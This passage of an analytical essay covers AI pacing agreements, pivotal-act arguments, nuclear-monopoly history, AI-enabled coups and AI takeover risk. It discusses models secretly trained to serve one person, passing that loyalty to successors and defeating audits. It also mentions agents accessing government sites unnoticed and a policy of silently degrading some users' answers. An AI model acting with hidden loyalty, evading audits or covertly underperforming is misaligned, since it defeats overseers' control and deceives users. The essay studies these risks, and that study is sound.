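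The evaluators matter most for trust between competitors, because they could report whether a company was keeping its commitments. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI followed. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Elon Musk of xAI also supported Anthropic CEO Amodei, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work.

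Competition law was an obstacle to a joint limit on the pace of development, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei therefore asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start working on safety.

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the executives' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Yet collective restraint is the only kind that helps if each company is afraid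 to slow down alone. The public replies to Amodei show that the executives liked his idea, but not that they made a deal.

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

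Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports. He also describes how OpenAI did not notice that its agents had accessed websites of two American government agencies until outside researchers found out. Competitors can hardly rely on a company's reports if the company can miss its own violations.

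The dispute over an exemption continued after the accord. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks. The American Conservative argued that pacing would create a cartel, because established companies could easily afford to comply with the rules while new ones would struggle. It also reported that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

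The companies can share test methods and accident reports without restricting what they sell. A joint speed limit is much harder to distinguish from a cartel, and an antitrust exemption for it would depend on the companies' own account of what safety requires. A law that applied to every developer would avoid this problem, since the companies would not need to agree among themselves. Amodei considers such regulation the most effective way to slow development. On 30 November he published a second essay with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

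He also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, in a post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A typical leading model stays on top for seven weeks, so the delay could be a serious sacrifice. But competitors cannot see when the training would otherwise have started. The evaluators might be able to tell them, but Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

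### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not limit AI development, and neither leader announced a way to verify compliance.

The first reactions to Amodei's plan in September 2026 were discouraging. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Chinese state media treated the plan as an attempt to hold China back. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes *China Daily*'s complaint that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". This complaint is about the terms, so it leaves room for a framework that China helps to write. Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins everything is a bigger obstacle,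 because it sets W to its maximum in the four-worlds model.

Amodei proposed four levels of agreement with authoritarian governments, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) and The New Indian Express describe. They get harder to check as they become more ambitious:

| Agreement | What each side would have to check |
|---|---|
| A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Secret weapons programmes |
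| Safety tests before release | Test results, which outsiders could partly repeat on released models |
| A speed limit on AI that improves itself | What happens inside data centres |
| A full pause | All large training projects, including secret ones |

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new AI looks the same from outside as one answering questions. Chips with built-in guarantees could make the difference visible, but that technology is not ready. In his second essay, Amodei called a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

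He also wants to restrict China's access to chips while American companies slow down. In the four-worlds model, chip controls can make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they can also make China less likely to join in. In the earlier case, the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. Suppose tighter chip controls raise this to 98%. A laggard that races against a pausing leader then wins only 8% of the time instead of 38%, so its recklessness is much less dangerous to everyone. But the level of C at which the laggard would agree to pause rises from 3.6 to 4.1.

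Limited agreements have worked before without much trust. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations. They left out underground tests, which they could not be sure of detecting. A ban between two governments on using AI to make biological weapons would be harder to verify, but neither has much to gain from a pandemic that could spread to its own people. Their agreement would not bind anyone else able to run a capable model, though the ban would have to cover them too.

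## The argument that power must be concentrated first

Somebody would have to enforce such a ban on people who never agreed to it. Some writers on AI go further, and argue that one holder or a small group must take control of the capability before anyone else gets it. The argument has four premises:

1. Unless somebody stops it, the capability will spread to many holders.
2. Among many holders, at least one will attack the others or cause mass destruction.
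3. Defence, deterrence and agreements will not hold against that attacker.
4. While there are few holders, one or more of them can stop the spread, and trying to do so is less dangerous than waiting.

If all four premises are true, the early holders should act while they can. The fourth premise matters as much as the other three combined. Suppose someone gives each of the first three an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are. Waiting then has a 51% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a failed attempt to stop the spread would be just as catastrophic, and a successful one would remove the danger, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 49%. Someone who gives each of those three premises a 50% chance would put the risk of waiting at only 12.5%, and should support an attempt only if its chance of success is above 87.5%.

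The main objections attack different parts of the argument:

| Objection | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| High costs and chip controls may keep the number of holders small | The capability will spread |
| With more holders, an attacker has more rivals to defeat | Someone will attack |
| A safe leading AI could help everyone protect themselves | Defence will not hold |
| Rivals who expect sabotage will race harder | Acting is less dangerous than waiting |
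| Nobody can enforce a ban for ever | A holder can stop the spread |
| Many institutions could stop the spread together | The conclusion that a few holders must do it |

### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too, because GPUs, the chips that run most AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. Even if the leading companies all held back, he argues, weaker ones would gain that ability later unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

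In his version, a well-meaning project could kill everyone by accident, because he thinks developers are not on course to align a very powerful AI. If each project had a 10% chance per year of doing so, the annual risk would rise from 10% with one project to 47% with six. Deterrence does not help against such accidents, because the people responsible do not expect them.

Yudkowsky concludes that the first project able to control such an AI must use it to stop the others. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs. He does not recommend this particular act, but thinks it shows roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He also denies that any "pivotal weak act" exists, arguing that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop determined rivals. Using an AI only to improve public debate, for example, would not stop a competitor six months behind.

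This is a problem for his own argument, because the project would have to control a dangerously capable AI on the first try, with rivals close behind, and he thinks that is extremely hard. He writes that he would accept an AI that performed the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The argument is therefore most convincing to someone who thinks that most projects will fail at alignment but that one careful project can succeed in time.

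### Herd's many-player dilemma

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* starts from the opposite assumption, that developers do solve alignment. The danger then is that holders, who face a prisoner's dilemma played only once, order their AIs to attack. An attacker might send drones against the people and data centres that control rival AIs, fake messages that set off nuclear launches, or drop objects from orbit. Herd thinks surprise attacks are easier to carry out than to stop, and credits Eli Tyre with a more systematic version of the reasoning, the weakest-front argument. The most vicious holder has the advantage, because whoever is willing to accept the most destruction has the most options.

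In the earlier example of two gunmen, attacking first became the better choice once the rival's chance of attacking exceeded 50%. With several rivals, the choice depends on the chance that at least one of them attacks.

Herd claims that the first attacker probably wins, but in the Lag-Attack-Defense model an attack is less likely to succeed when there are more rivals, because the attacker has to beat them all. The table combines the two effects, using the gunmen's payoffs. It shows how likely each rival must be to attack before a peaceful holder does better by striking first.

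| Holders | If one strike disables everyone | If each rival has an 8% chance of surviving the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 57% |
| 9 | 8% | 16% |
| 20 | 4% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column assumes that rivals survive independently and that the attacker gains nothing if even one does. With nine or more holders, these assumptions at least double the suspicion that peace can withstand, but they do not make up for the larger number of rivals. The figures also assume that a holder caught up in a war does a little better if it has struck too. If striking did not help, nobody would have a reason to attack out of fear alone.

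Herd's attacker might also grow in secret until it was stronger than all its rivals together, instead of fighting them one at a time. Suppose there are nine equal holders, and the attacker doubles its strength every month while the others double theirs every three months. It would match the other eight combined after four and a half months. With 20 holders it would need a little over six months, and with 1,000 about fifteen.

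More holders therefore add little protection against fast, hidden growth. They may add more against detectable growth, because more of them are watching. Herd suggests that the attacker could build underground or far from Earth, but the early doublings would presumably be much slower there. The disagreement with the model is largely about whether an industrial build-up can stay secret for months, and Herd gives no evidence on that.

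Herd hopes that a few holders with similar values will act together. They would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with their AIs and as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely so that other governments would cooperate. Forethought's coalition of democracies could be such a group. Joint action becomes less likely as more actors gain the capability. For example, if a holder needs every other holder to join, and each has an independent 80% chance of joining, it succeeds 51% of the time with three others and 17% with eight.

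### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project will probably build a dangerous AGI if the world lets every project continue. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he denies that the first developer should therefore destroy its rivals' hardware. He argues that a company will probably develop other startling capabilities before AGI, and that it can show these to influential people outside the industry who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those people can then help bring in regulation.

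He also argues that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. Staff move between companies, so rivals will hear of the plan. They will fear for their property and even their physical safety, which will make them race harder and take more risks. The project has to hire people willing to attack outsiders, and those people may come to distrust one another. Once they have a powerful tool, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them.

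Alarming rivals adds to the risk of catastrophe whether or not a project ever gets the chance to act on its plan. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of being first, and that acting would then reduce the risk by 30 percentage points. On average, the plan reduces the risk by three points. If it also alarms rivals enough to add four points, it increases the risk by one point overall.

Critch thinks humanity should develop some weapons that destroy hardware, like devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, for emergencies such as an AI escaping or a country building AGI recklessly. But he objects to AI companies planning to build and use them. He wrote with relief in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to favour pivotal acts.

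In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that many institutions could achieve the same result in stages. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of pulse devices that shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed parts of it. In the process, nobody would have to change the whole world at once, and no company would have to threaten the others. He admits that this requires a lot of coordination and does not predict that it will succeed.

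### The defenders' replies

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch left it vague, and that somebody would still have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He asked whether AI drones would kill leaders who resisted, and who would control the drones. Another commenter pointed out that a US-based network that detected a rogue AI in China might have to fire a missile into China, possibly on a false alarm.

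They are right that even when most institutions agree, the rest still need to be coerced. But Critch's point about fear largely holds. A company has less reason to panic over a law that several governments debate in public than over a competitor's secret plan to attack it.

Other defenders are more pessimistic about politics. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, some noted that governments had not even banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. They thought a unilateral act was far more likely to succeed than regulation. On this view, the plan's harmful side effects are not enough reason to reject it, because the alternatives may have almost no chance of working.

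Each side can cite events from 2026. The companies' calls for a slower pace are close to the reaction Critch hoped for, but the accord that followed had no effective enforcement.

A commenter on the EA Forum doubted a premise that Critch and Yudkowsky share. The commenter argued that if the first AGI is safe, its owner could use it to make vaccines, deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that harms people, and help rivals reach agreements. The owner's lead might also grow, because it would have the best technology and the most customers. The commenter conceded that a careful project might lose its lead to less careful ones.

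### The day after

Commenters also asked what the actor should do after destroying the world's GPUs. The designs, engineers and chip factories would still exist, so other countries could start again, and they would now have good reason to hide their work and treat the actor as an enemy. Destroying the factories would only delay them further. If there were a 5% chance each year that somebody evaded the ban and built a dangerous AI, the chance of this happening within 20 years would be 64%.

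The actor would therefore need either permanent enforcement or a plan for using the time. Herd suggests that the coalition work out how to build an AI that acts on good values instead of following orders, then hand control to it before a ruthless person takes over. Other defenders would end the immediate danger first and leave decisions about the long-term future to a process that lets people's values keep developing. Both plans require the actor to give up power when nobody can force it to.

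### The American monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 16 July 1945, when it tested the first one, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, American officials and scientists tried hard to predict how long the monopoly would last, and the Soviet test surprised even those whose forecasts had been roughly right.

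The American government could use its monopoly to bargain or to threaten, and it tried to bargain. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its proposal to the United Nations. He kept the consultants' idea of an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work, and added guaranteed punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first and controls afterwards. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the terms of both plans:

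| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet atomic resources | A ban, with all bombs destroyed within three months |
| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | Measures to check that states obey |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws |
| Who loses if the plan collapses halfway | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its secrets | The United States, which has no bombs left |

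Under Baruch's plan, the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could withdraw early and lose little. They think the dispute over the formal veto mattered less than it seemed, since war would have been the only real way to punish a great power.

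Some American planners had tried to reduce the risk of going first. The consultants' report would have spread the authority's plants across many countries, so that no country would hold all of them if the system collapsed. An earlier plan by the science adviser Vannevar Bush would have started with sharing basic research and moved in stages to inspections and sharing more sensitive information. Both ideas eased the commitment problem without removing it.

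The dispute over the order was probably not decisive. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows from Soviet archives that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, though within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

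The Americans also conceded little. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they were sending their soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and they refused to surrender the bomb without adequate controls. By the middle of 1946, on Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from taking effect.

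### Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed using the monopoly as a threat. In October 1945 he called for a confederation, led by the United States, that would invite the Soviet Union to join and could go to war if the Soviets refused. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, lists the conditions Russell set for such a war. Peaceful persuasion had to have failed, the war had to be winnable without exhausting the victors, the world government had to be democratic, and the war had to be intended to make later wars less likely. The Soviet Union could have kept its socialist system but would have lost the right to arm itself and wage war.

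Scholars disagree about whether this was a call for preventive war. Russell rejected an unconditional attack in a letter of September 1945, and until 1947 he usually said that the Soviets would probably give way. In May 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he wrote privately that he did not think they would yield without war. Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. But when the BBC asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered that it was "entirely true" (The Spectator, 1996).

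His reasoning compares a war soon with a worse war later. Let a be the chance that the Soviet Union yields to the threat, W the harm from a war while only one side has the bomb, L the harm from a war once both do, and m the chance of that later war if nobody makes the threat. If yielding would prevent the later war, the threat is worthwhile when

(1 − a) × W < m × L

Suppose an early war would be half as bad as a later one. If the chance of a later war is 10%, the threat is worthwhile only if the Soviet Union is more than 80% likely to yield. If the chance is 30%, the Soviet Union need only be more than 40% likely to yield. Above 50%, the threat is worthwhile even if the Soviet Union is certain to refuse. Russell thought a later war likely without world government, which may explain why he still favoured the threat in 1948. No such war has happened in the eight decades since, so he probably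 overestimated the chance of one, although the world may simply have been lucky.

Threats can also make a government less willing to yield. Blitz regrets that Russell never answered the American diplomat George Kennan, who warned in 1947 that public threats could leave the Kremlin unable to back down without losing prestige. Albert Einstein wanted world government as much as Russell did, but would have started it without the Soviet Union and allowed the Soviets to join later.

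### Why the United States did not use force

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. In 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen bomb cores, while planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The armed forces also had too few teams to assemble the bombs they had. President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile only in 1947. The stockpile did not pass 100 bombs until 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

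Even a larger attack might have failed. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the Harmon Report, an official 1949 study of the likely effects of dropping American atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The report predicted that the Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40% of its industry, but that the attack might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. Early studies also predicted that the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe. Secretary of State James Byrnes had already turned to international control in late 1945, after finding that the atomic monopoly did not help in talks with the Soviets.

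Some senior officers wanted to strike anyway. In the late 1940s the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Truman a report that recommended attacking an enemy before it could do serious damage, and they marked those passages for him. But striking first offended a strong American tradition, and preventive war never became official policy. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". General Orvil Anderson lost his command of the Air War College in 1950 after publicly recommending preventive war.

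NSC-68, a 1950 US government strategy paper that Blitz quotes, also warned that after a victory many people at home and abroad would doubt that the war had been just, and that a satisfactory international order would be hard to build. A company that had just destroyed its rivals' GPUs would face the same problem.

### How far the nuclear case applies to AI

The history of nuclear weapons supports the premise that a powerful technology spreads, though they spread slowly after 1949. The long peace among the nuclear states is only weak evidence against the premise that disaster follows when many actors hold such a technology, because none of those governments wanted mass destruction regardless of the consequences.

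Agreements have a mixed record. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) contrasts the failure of the Baruch Plan with the "partial measures" of the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. It suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. Such measures slow the technology's spread without requiring anyone to control the world, though they work better for uranium than for AI models.

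The case counts against Herd's hope that leaders will cooperate once they see the danger clearly. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the danger plain in 1945, and within a year the United States had adopted as policy a proposal that would normally have seemed utopian, but the negotiations still failed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own, so a better sequence of steps would probably not have prevented it. They also caution that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

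The American example provides less evidence about whether a sole holder could stop the spread by force. Nobody issued Russell's ultimatum, so nobody knows whether Stalin would have yielded. The example does show that a sole holder does not necessarily have a decisive advantage.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences that would make AI harder to monopolise than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, much of the knowledge is public, and progress in AI is harder for outsiders to detect than a nuclear test. The first holder today would also probably have a lead of months, whereas the United States had four years. But it could copy a trained model within hours instead of spending years building a stockpile, and the number of copies it could run would depend on how many chips it had.

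## What concentrated power risks

A sole holder that can copy a trained model within hours can use the copies to replace people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to pay taxes. Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers*, a 2026 essay on an OpenAI blog, describes the modern state as the product of long bargaining between rulers, owners of capital and the people. A ruler may no longer have to bargain if drones can enforce the law, AI can run the ministries and data centres can supply the revenue.

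### Why rulers have needed other people

Coups show this dependence most clearly. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an essay on LessWrong, follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh in treating coups as coordination games, in which each officer wants to be on the winning side. If an officer gains 1 by joining a successful coup and loses 4 by joining a failed one, joining makes sense only when success looks more than 80% likely. So the officers watch one another, and a few visible refusals can end the attempt. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but key units would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

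A plot that involves many people is also hard to keep secret. If each person has a 2% chance of reporting it, a plot with 200 members stays secret 2% of the time. One with five members and an obedient AI stays secret 90% of the time.

Democracies prevent coups mainly through shared ideas of who has the right to rule, through officials who can each say no, and through professional norms in the armed forces. These safeguards work only if a plotter needs many people's help.

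Citizens could lose their influence even if nobody plots against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. Once machines do the work better, companies and governments must replace people or lose out to rivals that do. They also point out that a state that relies on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens.

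Oil states are the nearest existing comparison, and many of them are autocracies, but Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So good institutions can survive a change in where the government gets its money, at least in a country that still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials.

### Three risk factors for a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power quickly. It identifies three risk factors, which can occur together.

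One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A head of state could insist that military and government systems put the leader's commands first, perhaps citing speed or security. As these systems replaced soldiers and officials, fewer people would be left to refuse an illegal order. The proposed safeguard is to require, in government contracts and the models' own instructions, that AI obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately.

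A rule that military AI must obey the law is clearest when everyone agrees on what the law is, but during a coup people often disagree. In 1993 Boris Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament, the Constitutional Court ruled against him, and the army shelled the parliament building on his orders. An army of law-abiding machines would have needed instructions about which institution's interpretation of the law to follow. Developers would have to make that choice in advance, and a leader planning a coup would try to influence it.

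Another risk factor is secret loyalty. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally while covertly serving that person. If the model then helps build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them, and compromised systems could eventually run much of the government and the army. The report's main safeguards are independent audits of models and of how companies train them, and internal security strict enough that no one, including the chief executive, can tamper with a model unnoticed.

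If each of three independent audits has a 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, there is an 88% chance that at least one will find it. But the audits are not independent if they rely on the same methods, and a company far ahead of its auditors may know how to defeat them all.

Buying military AI from several companies makes it less likely that all of it is secretly disloyal, but more likely that some of it is. If each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of having sold a disloyal model, the chance that all three have done so is one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one has is 14%. This trade-off is worthwhile only if a third of the armed forces cannot take over alone. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when everyone else stayed in barracks, so the loyal systems would also have to be ready to resist.

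The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. The proposed safeguard is to share these capabilities with several independent bodies and tell outsiders what the models can do. Hadshar has since told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that several branches of government should have the best AI systems. She also argued that gradual concentration of power deserves attention, as well as deliberate coups.

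Sharing the technology increases the number of actors who hold it, which was the original problem, but sharing it among about ten institutions would be enough to avoid concentrating power. These institutions have many employees, which adds some risk that one of them would use the technology for destruction, but the risk is far lower than if a company published the model.

### The 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Forethought's newsletter published the estimate in November 2026.

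The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that both assumptions hold should therefore put the probability of this outcome at about 14%, leaving aside any other way it might happen.

Most of the risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader account for about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total. The main obstacle to those routes is the company's own government, which could notice the company's growing power and step in.

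These figures are mostly judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges. Breaking a guess into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it also compounds small errors. A route with five steps has an 8% chance if each step has a 60% chance, and a 17% chance if each has a 70% chance.

A joint effort by a democratic government and its leading company might block one of the two largest routes, in which an autocracy gets ahead. But it would also bring together the two parties that take over in the other. So even if its numbers are right, the estimate doesn't clearly support having democracies concentrate power before the technology spreads.

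### Whether a company could overpower a state

The low figure for companies depends on governments noticing in time. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains why they might not. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the few months that now separate the leading companies could become a far larger gap in capability.

If capability doubles once a year, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival is about 19% more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the company eight times as capable as its rival.

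People increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. If one company's system were far better than all the others, only that system could protect people against itself. Police and armed forces would have to rely on the company. Cotra writes that if its AI obeyed the chief executive rather than the normal chain of command, the government would in effect be in the hands of foreign double agents. The company could also withhold its best model from sale and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

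Even a superintelligence would need time to build weapons, however. The company's data centres and staff are on some state's territory, and an alarmed government could cut the electricity or arrest the directors. The company could win only if the state was slow to notice or already too dependent on the company to act. Dependence seems the more realistic danger, because a government might welcome each step towards it as an improvement in its services.

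Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another, but sees a conflict with safety, since a company in a close race has less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in two legal requirements:

- a company must offer for sale any model that it uses internally
- a company must train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop the chief executive from secretly training them otherwise

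Outsiders would have to verify both. One drawback of the sales requirement is that it would have ruled out Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, unless the law made exceptions. A company could then use the exceptions to keep its best models to itself.

A commenter on the essay thought it more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise AI companies and decide what their models should obey. In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht also expects states to take control, because they have done so with every powerful military technology since the tank. He considers the security risks real, but fears that intelligence agencies or political appointees will end up controlling the most capable AI, and that their control will become entrenched.

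### One Western project or several

A government that took over AI development might merge the leading companies into one project. Hadshar and Davidson compare that option with keeping several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They look at three things that would change:

| | How one project might help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | No Western competitors, and pooled chips could lengthen the lead over China | China might merge its own projects or blockade Taiwan, and a merged project could be slow and bureaucratic |
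| Security against theft | Fewer systems to protect, and more government help | A bigger prize attracts earlier and more serious attacks, and governments could help to protect several projects too |
| Power concentration | Designers could build in checks and wide access | Nobody else would have the expertise and motive to expose abuses |

Competition makes Western companies hurry, but it also leads them to examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible and try to win customers who want safe products. Regulation could encourage these practices and limit the haste. A merger of the companies might even make it harder to slow down at the critical moment. If politicians had justified the merger as the way to beat China, they would find it awkward to pause, however large the lead.

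Forethought thinks that a single project's models would be harder to steal, but that China would want them more. The extra security would therefore help more against weaker thieves, including terrorists, than against the Chinese state.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would have no rival selling similar services, so people outside it would probably get less capable AI at higher prices. The president would also find it easier to direct one project than five. The project's designers could require it to license its models to many companies and could limit its right to lobby or buy media firms. But these checks would depend on policy, which is easier to reverse than competition.

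An episode from 2026 shows how competition and outside scrutiny can restrain a company. Anthropic had a policy under which its products could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. It reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, concludes from this that "good intentions are not a governance system". Anthropic's critics knew enough to understand what the policy meant and were free to complain. Under a secret national project, many of them would work for the project and be bound to silence.

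Forethought concludes that a single project is probably worse overall than several because it concentrates power, but is very unsure. It thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either is done. It also doesn't accept that a merger is inevitable. For example, if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, the market has room for at least two projects. A government could also stop a leader from pulling away by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

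One objection is that this verdict underrates AI takeover, in which AI itself seizes power. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of takeover near 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

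A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that a single project would cut the takeover risk by a quarter because it could be more careful. It also assumes that, if alignment works, a single project would raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 20% to 26%, and that takeover and dictatorship are equally bad.

| Takeover risk with several projects | Total risk, several projects | Total risk, one project |
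|---|---|---|
| 8% | 26% | 30% |
| 24% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

With these invented numbers, a single project is the better choice when the takeover risk is above about 24%. If it cut that risk by only a tenth, the threshold would be about 45%. If it intensified the race with China so much that takeover became no less likely, it would be worse at any level of risk. The objection therefore depends on two claims, that the risk of takeover is high and that a single project would lower it. Christiano's estimate supports only the first claim.

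### The argument from a single draw

The choice between one dominant actor and many also arises if the actors are AIs that pursue their own goals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one of them defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values.

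With 100 such AIs, there is a 98% chance that at least five are aligned. The aligned AIs could bargain on humanity's behalf, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many AIs are safer than one.

Allies may be too weak to protect humanity, but the argument only requires that humanity has a better than 10% chance of being safe when 10% of the AIs are its allies. That is plausible if the AIs mostly trade and bargain, and much less plausible if they fight.

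Persistent conflict is the main weakness, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge. A single draw is a one-time risk, whereas the danger of a ruinous war recurs every year. If allied AIs had a 40% chance of protecting humanity in peacetime, and each year carried a 2% chance of a war that killed everyone, humanity would have a 15% chance of lasting 50 years and a 5% chance of lasting 100. The single draw offers better odds after about 69 years, unless the AIs find a way to make war less likely.

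The argument also assumes that whether one AI is an ally is independent of whether the others are. But Cotra expects developers to train most of them in broadly similar ways. If any flaw in one were shared by all, 100 AIs would include either 100 allies or none, and humanity would face the same odds as with a single AI, plus the risk of war.

The reasoning applies only partly to human holders. Ruthless people try harder to gain sole control, so whoever gains it is more likely to be ruthless than a person chosen at random. Power may also change whoever has it. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who would object if they didn't, and a sole holder of a transformative capability would depend on nobody.

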